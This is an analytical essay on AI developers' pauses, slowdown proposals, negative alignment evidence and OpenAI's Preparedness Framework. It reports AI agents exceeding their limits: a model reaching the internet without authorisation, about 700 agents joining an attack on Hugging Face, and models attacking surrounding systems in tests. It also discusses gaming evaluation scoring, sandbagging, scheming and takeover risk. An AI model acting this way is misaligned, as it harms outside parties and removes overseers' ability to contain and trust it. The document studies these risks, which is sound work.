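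These measures differ greatly in how much they delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
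| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week pretraining delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay happens once and the company's other research continues during it, whereas the waiting period applies to one model after another. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the company keeps the waiting period for as long as AI is automating research. They also measure only lost speed, and the delay could be worth far more than two or three days of slower progress if Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its models from theft.

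### What set the pauses off

| Pause | Trigger | Length | Basis for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | July security incident; signs of critical hacking ability | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
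| OpenAI: training and internal use of frontier models | A research model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days | Break-out tests, then repairs |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in internal tests | Shelved in late September | A judgement about capability and unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic: pretraining of the next model | No incident; a wish for a higher safety standard | At least six weeks | The company's satisfaction with its progress |

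The clearest case of a condition set in advance is the "Critical" threshold, which OpenAI published before Astra existed. OpenAI applied stricter rules on 7 August because it suspected that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it reached that conclusion more than three weeks later. Acting on suspicion is how a condition should work when the evidence is incomplete. However, the threshold concerned hacking ability, and OpenAI gave the July incident equal weight when it explained the two-week pause.

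No published condition seems to have triggered the September pause or Anthropic's pretraining delay. OpenAI's decision to shelve the release came closer to applying a stopping condition for alignment, because it followed tests of whether a model stays within its authority. But OpenAI said it weighed that behaviour against capability, and it did not cite a limit that the model had exceeded.

None of the five pauses followed a finding that automated alignment research had failed, such as OpenAI's reviewers missing planted errors or a safety assessment written largely by AI turning out to be wrong. A security incident is much easier to act on, because someone's systems have been broken into and the victim may go public. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work for weeks without a government order, but weak evidence that it would do so over a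 disputed safety assessment, with no victim and a launch date approaching.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a pause took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. Its prospectus of 26 October had already told investors about a pretraining delay of more than a month, and the blogger accepts that the schedule really changed, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk. A developer that wants people to believe its next pause could give an outside evaluator the training schedule beforehand and access to its records of computing power.

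### What a developer needs before it pauses

A pause leaves expensive staff and hardware without their usual work. Amodei said the delay had let Anthropic put more people on safety and monitoring, and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. That number is hard to judge without knowing how serious the vulnerabilities were, but it suggests that the security work was overdue. Extra staff may be harder to use in alignment research. A specialist in making training runs faster can help secure a computing cluster within days, but may need months to learn how to judge an argument about scheming. A developer could train those people before it needs them, and keep a list of alignment experiments ready to run on the freed computing power.

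The developer also needs a restart test. OpenAI's September test shows one way to do this for security, but a team can find and repair weaknesses without learning how many remain. Two teams working separately could estimate the total. Suppose one finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two-thirds, so its 10 are probably about two-thirds of all the weaknesses. The estimated total is then 15, of which the teams have found 14. If they had only 3 in common, the estimate would be 40, with 21 still to find, and restarting would be hard to justify.

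This works only if the teams search independently and the weaknesses are about equally easy to find. Two teams of agents built on the same model would tend to find and miss the same weaknesses, so the estimate of how many remained would be too low. One of the teams should therefore be human, or at least use another company's model.

A restart test for alignment is harder to design. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given very hard hacking tasks would try to attack the surrounding systems instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. This is the right kind of test to run before restarting, because it checks for the behaviour that caused the incident. But a developer that trains against one failure and then tests for the same failure learns little about others, and Astra often recognises when it is being tested. The test should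 include problems that the repair team did not know about, and the plan should specify what happens if the model never passes.

Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause on training. By Lermen's growth estimate, the first run after a six-month pause could use about three times as much effective compute as before. A developer that restarts with the largest model it can train would therefore widen the gap between Agent N and Agent N+1, and could make its alignment problem worse. It would do better to restart with an intermediate model, even though that takes longer.

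Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a developer that pauses alone will lose more ground to competitors as AI takes over research. A company that stops for a month today gives its rivals about a month, but a rival whose AI could do all the work of AI research might make several months of progress in that time. A developer with a three-month lead could pause for three months today without falling behind, but for only one month if its rival were moving three times as fast.

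A developer therefore needs to decide beforehand how much of its lead it will give up, and review that figure as research speeds up. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks is a substantial share of most leads. If a company has already used its lead to prepare a product launch, it won't have that time when a safety problem turns up.

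### Christiano's case for slowing down early

If pausing gets more expensive as research speeds up, developers have a reason to slow down before they have detected any failure. Christiano made a broader case for this in three lectures in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which includes its Safety and Security Committee, but was speaking only for himself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

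1. AI is starting to automate AI research, so capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two.
2. Current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising this sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and no other fix is yet dependable.
3. There is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some of that risk falls within the next six to twelve months.
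4. Developers and governments lack the security, governance and risk management to stop at the point when stopping will matter most.
5. They should therefore probably slow down now, until they have built those things.

The fourth step separates this from an ordinary stopping condition. A developer that plans to stop on a warning sign assumes that it will be able to. Christiano thinks that shutting down a system that is trying to take over would be harder than it sounds, and his reason to slow down is that developers lack a dependable way to stop.

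The longer developers wait to slow down, the more sharply they have to slow. Suppose they need 12 months to build reliable ways of stopping, but at the current pace they will have dangerous systems in 9. If they slow down at once, they have to work at 75% of their current speed. If they wait six months, they have to spread the remaining three months of progress over six, which means half speed. If they wait eight months, they have to drop to a quarter. The later cuts would also come when the products are most valuable and rivals are moving fastest.

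The example assumes that work on the brakes, such as security and governance, continues at full speed during the slowdown. If that work advances only when a crisis frightens people into acting, slowing down early may just postpone it. For a company with a limited lead, the AI 2040 roadmap instead saves most of the delay for when AI can do much more safety research per month. A company acting alone has to choose between slowing early and saving its lead for later, but it could do both if governments slowed the whole industry early, because no company would then have to use up its lead.

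Christiano puts the chance of AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes the chance is much lower in practice, and says that no model or historical comparison can settle the number. His conclusion would hold at a much lower figure, because even a 5% chance of permanently losing control would justify a lot of delay if the delay reliably lowered it. The weaker part of his argument is that a slowdown would produce working brakes, which depends on what people do with the time.

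Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes there that he wants to slow down, but he rejects a halt unless he comes to believe that building AI safely is impossible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks he would find that out and then stop.

### Moving resources away from the riskiest research

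The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is less sure that a slowdown is necessary and proposes a narrower measure than a halt. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a response to an open letter from AI company employees, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that any pacing should start by specifying thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies cross a threshold, policy would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

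The second part handles the problem of idle staff and computing power rather well. A company whose researchers switch to safety, or to helping hospitals use existing models, still has useful work and some revenue, so it loses less by complying and has less reason to look for a way out. Anthropic voluntarily did a version of this when it transferred staff in the autumn, but without a published threshold.

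But somebody has to decide which research is riskiest. An agent that gets better at finding mistakes in code is useful both for checking safety experiments and for building a more capable successor. If companies classify their own projects, they can relabel much of their capabilities research as work on reliability. Outsiders could instead judge projects by what they produce. If a project classified as safety work keeps raising scores on general capability tests, it is probably capabilities research.

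The proposal also depends on recognizing the threshold in time. Fist and colleagues recommend that companies publish how far they have automated their research. They also warn that their own preferred approach will be impossible without preparation. They agree with Christiano that the mechanisms for slowing down must exist before anyone needs them, but disagree with him about what companies should do in the meantime. That disagreement is essentially about how much dangerous progress companies could make before the mechanisms are ready.

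They set five tests for any policy. It should:

- target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous;
- not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

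A company could apply most of these to its own failure clause. A pause that stops Agent N+1's research but leaves existing products running will meet less resistance than one that stops everything, so it is more likely to last.

### What pausing costs

The direct cost can be modest. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the July hack. OpenAI said its new protections had come at "great cost" and had delayed frontier research. That delay is probably a larger loss than the money spent on the investigation.

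Investors might make a serious pause far more expensive. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which the company loses perhaps $2 billion of its valuation a day after finding that its safety arguments no longer hold. The post predicts that managers under that pressure would try the cheapest repairs before stopping any training. This is a more plausible danger than open defiance of the policy.

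The market's actual response to the November delay was very different. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Some of the rise may have been unrelated to the delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which Tech Trenches notes forced index funds to buy. The delay was also limited to six weeks, was not prompted by an incident, and came at a company that had released new models earlier that month. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to an open-ended stop caused by a scheming model.

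Slowing AI development can also harm people outside the companies. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* broadly supports developing the ability to slow AI development, but accepts that restraint could delay the benefits of safe superintelligence for people alive now. Someone with an illness that better AI might help to cure could lose a great deal from a two-year delay. Fist and colleagues worry more that governments would carry out a slowdown badly, and are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

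These drawbacks are a good argument for narrow pauses with a clear restart test, but a weaker one for waiting until the danger is certain. A developer that waits will have to stop for longer, and at a time when each month of pausing does it more harm.

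## Publishing evidence of failure, and changing policy or method

A developer that pauses because its alignment work is failing reduces the danger from its own systems, but its competitors may be relying on the same methods. If it publishes what went wrong, those competitors can check whether they have the same problem. Such negative evidence is a finding that a safety method does not work, or that nobody can show a system to be safe.

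### Four kinds of negative evidence

| Finding | What would convince outsiders | What they could still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A method works on small models but fails on larger ones | A forecast of the failure, published before the test, and the same result at another company | Whether the tests of small and large models are comparable |
| A misaligned behaviour survives every attempted fix | A full list of the attempts, and access to the model for people who want to try others | Whether a better fix exists |
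| A serious attempt at a safety case fails | The unfinished argument, with the missing steps marked | Whether the team had enough time and skill |
| A proof that a type of method cannot work | The proof itself, which mathematicians anywhere can check | Whether real systems meet its assumptions |

Suppose a method removes 90% of a small model's deceptive answers, 80% of a medium-sized model's and 60% of a large one's. The developer forecasts less than 40% for its next model, and the result is 35%. Outsiders would have good reason to think that the method becomes less effective as models grow, particularly if another company saw the same decline. But a harder test could also produce a decline, and Chen and colleagues point out that researchers have to adapt benchmarks to each model because the tasks get easier as models improve. Testing every model on both the old questions and the new ones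 would help separate the two explanations.

A behaviour that disappears after a fix may only have become harder to detect, so the finding that a model still lies after 30 fixes is clearer than the finding that the thirtieth fix worked.

Outsiders can't try further fixes without access to the model. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* reports that Anthropic did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to security organisations outside the United States, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested OpenAI's Astra before its public release. Christiano has said that the question of how to measure AI systems "cannot really be settled well behind closed doors", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

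A failed safety case is probably the most useful finding for a developer that automates its alignment research, because the programme exists to produce such a case and the developer badly wants it to succeed. But the evidence might be hard to review, since it could run to thousands of papers written by AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a small number of new papers that summarise a large body of research. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers, and its success would show how much information they had kept. Outside reviewers could read the new papers, though these might repeat any error that runs through the originals.

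### A failed search and a demonstration

When a team looks for a solution and doesn't find one, outsiders learn only that this team failed, and a confident competitor will assume it can do better.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that some method can align the next generation of systems. If such a method exists, a good team has a 40% chance of finding it within two years. The team finds nothing. The chance that a method exists falls only to

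0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

Suppose the team instead tests one method that has a 50% chance of working on larger models. The test gives a bad result, which would happen 90% of the time if the method didn't work and 5% of the time if it did. The chance that the method works drops to about 5%.

The demonstration is much stronger evidence, but it covers only one method. Failed searches cover more methods, and several together would be stronger evidence if the teams tried different things. Christiano doubts that teams currently do. In *Returning to ARC*, he sorts most alignment research into three groups: shaping how models generalise from their training, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. He thinks the approaches within each of the first two groups could all fail together, and that detecting misalignment is of limited use if nobody can fix it. Ten failures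 within one group may therefore be only weak evidence about an approach outside it.

### Who needs to know

Other developers can use a negative finding soonest, by testing their own models before they train larger ones. It is less clear whether they would also stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief in the industry that a slowdown may be necessary but that no company can risk slowing down alone.

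Good evidence could change that calculation. Suppose a company values winning at 1, stopping at 0 and a catastrophe at −20. If it thinks its next system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, going ahead is worth 0.98 − 0.4 = 0.58. If published evidence raises its estimate to 10%, going ahead is worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and the company should stop out of self-interest. This assumes that stopping removes the danger. If its rivals are about to build the same kind of system, the company faces much of the risk anyway, so the evidence has to persuade them too.

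Governments can help by paying for replication, arranging access for evaluators, negotiating with other governments and receiving details that would be dangerous to publish. The public can't easily judge a claim about a model's internals, but voters can punish a government for ignoring a claim that several independent groups have confirmed.

Fist and colleagues recommend that companies publish most of what they know about automated AI research and share some particularly sensitive information only with the US government. They would make disclosure compulsory only for matters such as risk management and safety incidents, which several bills in Congress also cover. Companies might or might not have to disclose a finding that an alignment method has failed, so a failure clause should specify in advance which findings the company will publish.

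### Reasons to keep quiet

A company has a commercial reason not to publish evidence that it cannot show its model to be safe, because the model is its main product. It may also fear that publishing would help competitors. Fist and colleagues think this second concern is manageable, since most leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry's general technical measures. This argument is weaker for an unexpected failure, which may be new to everyone.

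Security is a better reason for withholding details than for withholding the result. A full account of how a model got past its monitors could help an attacker, and later models might learn from it if it appeared in their training data. A company could give the full account to evaluators and publish only the conclusion, along with the evaluators' judgement of it.

Lawyers may advise silence too, because a written finding that nobody can show a model is safe would help anyone who later sued over harm. Employees also face legal limits on what they can say. In an earlier letter covered by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". Six signed anonymously.

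Fist and colleagues recall that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and that Google published detailed results in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. AI companies now disclose little of this kind. Researchers in most fields are also less likely to write up failures than successes, which can mislead others. If 20 teams test a useless method and each has a 5% chance of a lucky result, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to succeed. Other researchers might then read one favourable paper and never hear of the 19 failures.

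Companies sometimes publish findings that count against their own methods. OpenAI, for example, said that it could rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, but it said this alongside a model that it still considered fit to release.

### The July incident

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI didn't choose when the public first heard about the attack. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research published outside reports on the incident, and OpenAI published its own. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

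This is strong evidence of what the agents did, because outside investigators examined their behaviour and reasoning and a separate company had suffered the break-in. It is weaker evidence that alignment methods cannot prevent such behaviour, because a developer can treat an incident like this as a failure of containment and repair the test environment. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that when Anthropic disclosed its own three incidents, it said that it had deliberately run the models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards and that misconfigured environments had contributed. Containment and alignment can both have failed, since a better-aligned model would have stayed out of other people's systems even when it was able to get in.

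In his November lectures, Christiano argued that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. Those differences are large, but he thinks more capable models could close them without any conceptually new kind of behaviour. The incident can't establish that, but developers could test part of the claim by predicting how often successive models will attack surrounding systems in a simulation, then publishing the forecasts with the results.

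### The employees' letter

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, between the first news of the attack and the outside reports. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

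The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry want the option of a slowdown, but it contains no evidence that an alignment method has failed. Fist and colleagues examined its claims and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI development or how severe the risks would be. A reader who already doubted the danger would learn from the letter only that more than a thousand well-informed people were worried.

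The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, as Willison noted, so it's hard to say whether the letter was a warning from individuals or from their companies. A chief executive who signs an employees' letter expresses his own view but doesn't commit his company to publish or stop anything.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and said the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed the next day. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Axios article *Anthropic insiders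 warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

Neither man claimed that current models could cause extinction. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon said outright that they could not, and he suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable.

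Critics say that such warnings advertise the companies' products and invite regulation that would favour large incumbents. This criticism fits Coxon poorly, because he gave up money to speak. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, which happens after six months. His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere. But he also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors and that he was worried about what growing pressure would lead to, so his warning is a forecast rather than an eyewitness account of failure. Some of the coverage obscured this distinction. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) attributed his resignation to what he saw in three years "at the lab", although he spent most of that time at OpenAI.

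Hubinger's statement is closer to negative evidence, since the head of alignment science at a leading developer presumably knows whether the company has a plan. But he didn't publish a failed experiment or an unfinished safety case that would show outsiders what is missing. Axios calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but argues that it would be reckless not to take them seriously. That seems about right, since statements like these justify asking a company for its evidence but can't replace that evidence.

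Eastern Eye described Hubinger's post as an "admission" that Anthropic has no plan it considers sufficient. Hubinger was giving his own view, and he added that he believed the company was trying its best. A warning from Anthropic itself, of the kind it promised in 2023, would carry more weight because a company can release data that its employees have to keep confidential, give evaluators access to the model, and stop the work it is warning about. If a company announced that its methods had failed but carried on training, its competitors would have little reason to believe it.

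A company could also cheaply check some of its employees' claims. Coxon and Marks both made claims about what their colleagues believe. An anonymous staff survey, run by an outsider and broken down by seniority, would show whether those claims were right, but not whether the colleagues' beliefs about AI were.

### The Alignment Research Center as a backup

A developer that accepts its methods have failed needs something else to try. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He has returned to lead the Alignment Research Center, which is now his main focus, because he considers its approach the most promising single backup if they do.

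The centre wants to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave in new situations, and then train it so that its predicted behaviour improves. For example, a model might tell the truth only when it believes it is in training. It would always tell the truth in training, but an explanation of why would reveal the condition.

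Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood almost every surprising result of this kind. Neural networks are the main exception so far. Nobody can work out from the internals of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve a simple type of maths problem, so researchers have to run it and count. The second assumption is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which he thinks is less than 50% likely.

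*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that a method that explains a model's good performance could leave out scheming, because scheming does nothing to improve performance in training. A method that explained everything would waste most of its effort on irrelevant details. A researcher who has since returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that ARC's answers are much clearer in 2026 than a year earlier, but not necessarily more comforting. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists another missing part, a mathematically precise measure of which behaviour is good.

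Christiano gives the centre about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and the centre is equally likely to succeed whether or not they do, its backup would be needed and ready in 2.5% of cases, and needed but not ready in 22.5%. He estimates that the work might reduce the risk of takeover from 20% to 19.6%. This could easily justify the cost of a small research group, but no developer should treat such a backup as a reason to continue with a dangerous plan.

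Several backups would be better. Ten independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Real projects would share some assumptions, and Christiano thinks very few are as promising as this one, so the real chance would be lower.

Christiano thinks that if the centre's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months. He also told reporters there is a real chance that within 6 to 18 months there will be AI systems that humanity could not control. The centre might therefore discover that its method doesn't work at about the time a developer wants to switch to it. He still thinks it is worth starting now, because he expects any extra time developers gain later to be chaotic and short of human attention.

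### Narrower systems

A developer could also keep automating its research but give up on general agents. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. The developer could use AI only for crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and have people do fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model.

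Automating only crisp tasks could be possible almost immediately, because AI systems already do a good deal of mathematics and programming. It would suit theoretical work particularly well, and the Alignment Research Center is hiring someone to automate as much of its own research as possible. But progress would soon be limited by how quickly people could do the fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks that look crisp often contain judgement calls, such as which behaviours a test should look for. And a system that does only crisp tasks isn't necessarily safe, since breaking into someone else's network is also a crisp task.

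The larger obstacle is commercial, because a company that restricted itself to narrow systems would have to compete with rivals selling general ones. It might therefore use narrow systems only for its safety research and continue to train general models for customers. That would make the research easier to trust but would not make the general models safer.

### Human-led research during a slowdown

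People could instead do most of the research themselves while developers hold back new models. These researchers would still use older, better-understood AI systems, but would choose the questions and judge the answers.

This fallback is the easiest to understand and the slowest. If a solution needs 3,000 researcher-years and 500 people can do the work, they would need six years even if they could divide it perfectly. Christiano thinks developers and governments could probably delay uncontrollable AI for months or years, but that a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

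A company acting alone would have far less time. In the pseudonymous forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) estimates that Anthropic would have less than a month's lead to use for alignment research when it mattered. In a month, those 500 people would complete about 1.4% of the work. Human-led research is therefore realistic only if several companies slow down, or if the problem turns out to be much smaller.

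A developer that slows down also has to keep others from getting its dangerous models. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as worrying that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, there is a good chance the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. Christiano would rather pause progress on frontier algorithms before anyone builds such a system. A developer that plans to fall back on human researchers therefore needs strong security before it trains a model it might have to hold back.

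## How OpenAI's plans treat failure

OpenAI has published plans for automated alignment since 2022. Since then, it has become much more specific about what it will do when a model gains a dangerous capability, but only a little more specific about what it will do if its alignment research fails.

The 2022 plan is the vaguest about failure. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that evaluation could be flawed or that the AI assistants could be too dangerous to use, but they didn't say what measurement would reveal either problem, who would judge it, or what OpenAI would do next.

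### The Superalignment footnote

In July 2023 Leike and Sutskever wrote that the Superalignment project was not guaranteed to succeed but that they were optimistic. They defined success in a footnote to that sentence, where they wrote that solving the problem "includes providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety ..." that it has been solved. Their one sentence about failure was that if they "fail to have a very high level of confidence" in their solutions, they hope their findings let them "and the community plan appropriately".

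The definition of success is demanding because OpenAI couldn't meet it just by convincing itself. Leike explained in his AXRP interview that people easily persuade themselves of things they have an incentive to believe. He wanted independent auditors to check the work, and said his own team could not audit OpenAI because the team was part of the company.

However, the footnote doesn't specify who belongs to the community or how many members OpenAI has to convince. Suppose 70% of machine-learning researchers accept a solution but 70% of safety researchers reject it. OpenAI could reasonably call that either a success or a failure. Leike noted that experts disagreed about how hard alignment was and which research was most promising, so a split verdict was quite likely. OpenAI could have settled the question in advance by naming a panel and the majority required.

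The sentence about failure is much weaker. It leaves all the planning until after the failure, when there may be little time for it, and it expresses a hope rather than a commitment. In another footnote, Leike and Sutskever mention that models might become able to detect and undermine supervision during training, but they don't say how they would respond to such sabotage.

### Leike's answer and his timetable

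Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Leike what would happen if capable models arrived on schedule but the alignment methods proved harder than expected. Leike said OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal. It might then look for a way to get more time, or change its approach if the original one was misguided. He conceded that this was "a pretty high-level answer", but unlike the footnote, it specifies who would be told about the failure.

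Leike also gave Filan a timetable:

- By mid-2025, the team would have a good idea of which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher.
- By mid-2026, it would have mostly finished building that researcher.
- By mid-2027, it would have solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

These dates could have worked as early warnings, but Leike didn't say what OpenAI would do if it missed one. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher in March 2028, after the deadline for the whole Superalignment project. Leike had said that a delay caused by models not being capable enough would be fairly harmless, since the problem would then be less urgent. His reasoning only partly applies to the actual delay, because although models can't yet run research programmes unaided, Astra has already reached OpenAI's highest level of hacking capability.

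He was more precise about signals, one of which was the discriminator-critique gap. It measures how often a model detects a flaw but doesn't report it. Researchers plant flaws in good answers and train one copy of a model to tell the flawed answers from the originals. They then ask another copy to criticise the flawed answers, and count how often it mentions the planted flaw. If the first copy detects 90 flaws out of 100 and the second mentions only 60, the model appears able to detect about 30 flaws that it doesn't report.

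Leike said a large gap would be very worrying, but he didn't say how large a gap would make OpenAI stop. The test's advantage is that nobody needs to know the right answer to the original task, only that the altered version is worse. It assumes that training can draw out whatever knowledge of the flaws the model has, and Leike thought there was good reason to believe this.

### The end of the team and its 20%

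Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months into the four-year plan. The company disbanded their team and moved its work to other research groups. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received the promised 20% of computing power. They spoke anonymously, but their agreement is fairly strong evidence.

The pledge had won OpenAI some credit with its critics. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Mowshowitz called it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower", though he doubted that the plan would work. But the pledge's wording made it hard to enforce. OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 on aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. It called the new team its chief bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work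 towards the 20%.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by that July. It would then have pledged 20 units to alignment by mid-2027, or about 4 by the time the team closed in May 2024 if it spread them evenly. Even if it had provided nothing by then, it could still have said that it would catch up later. And if its total supply grew tenfold in the meantime, the full 20 units would be only 2% of the new total. A pledge like this needs a yearly minimum and a rule for what counts toward it.

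A promise to report failure also needs to hold after a reorganisation. Leike had promised that OpenAI would tell the public if it missed the goal, but neither he nor OpenAI, in its announcement, said who would do so if the team no longer existed. A developer can avoid this problem by assigning the duty to a permanent office, such as a board committee, and by treating the closure of the responsible team as a failure it must report.

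### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's most detailed commitments are in a separate policy on dangerous capabilities. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), appeared five months after the Superalignment announcement. The second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. It covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

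Each of the three capabilities has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to severe harm considerably more dangerous, and OpenAI promises not to release it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level could open up an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. If a model reaches the Critical level for any of the three, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

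OpenAI has a stopping condition for the activity that matters most for automated alignment, which is fully automated AI research. It calls this Critical self-improvement and gives two indicators. The leading indicator is a research agent with superhuman ability. The lagging indicator is progress, sustained for several months, at a rate that produces a full generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

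A company that waited for the lagging indicator would stop very late. At the rate in OpenAI's own example, one generation every four weeks, three months would be enough for about three new generations, and the framework is meant to prevent OpenAI from building even one of them without adequate safeguards. The leading indicator would give an earlier warning, but using it requires a test of what counts as superhuman research. OpenAI will need that test fairly soon, because the automated researcher it wants by March 2028 would be close to this threshold.

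The halt also lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises that the safeguards will sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so writing them down isn't enough. But OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether it has been met, so it largely controls how long the halt lasts.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group has to be confident in the safeguards before it recommends a release, so OpenAI's written policy is to stop by default. OpenAI promises to publish results for major releases, but that promise doesn't clearly cover a model that it halts in development and never releases.

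#### Where alignment comes in

The thresholds are based on what a model can do, and OpenAI considers alignment when it chooses the safeguards. It can argue that a capable model is safe because the model can't act alone, holds good values, follows instructions, works under effective oversight, or has no way to cause harm. To argue that a model holds good values, OpenAI would have to show "sufficiently minimal indications" of behaviour such as deception or scheming, but it doesn't say how few indications would be sufficient.

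OpenAI classes sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards only as "research categories", which have no thresholds. If OpenAI finds a model sandbagging, the suggested response is to test it in a better way or assume it is more capable than it appeared. That is sensible for a hacking test. It is less useful for alignment research, where the danger is that the agent has done poor work on its successor's safety, because assuming the agent is more capable doesn't fix that work.

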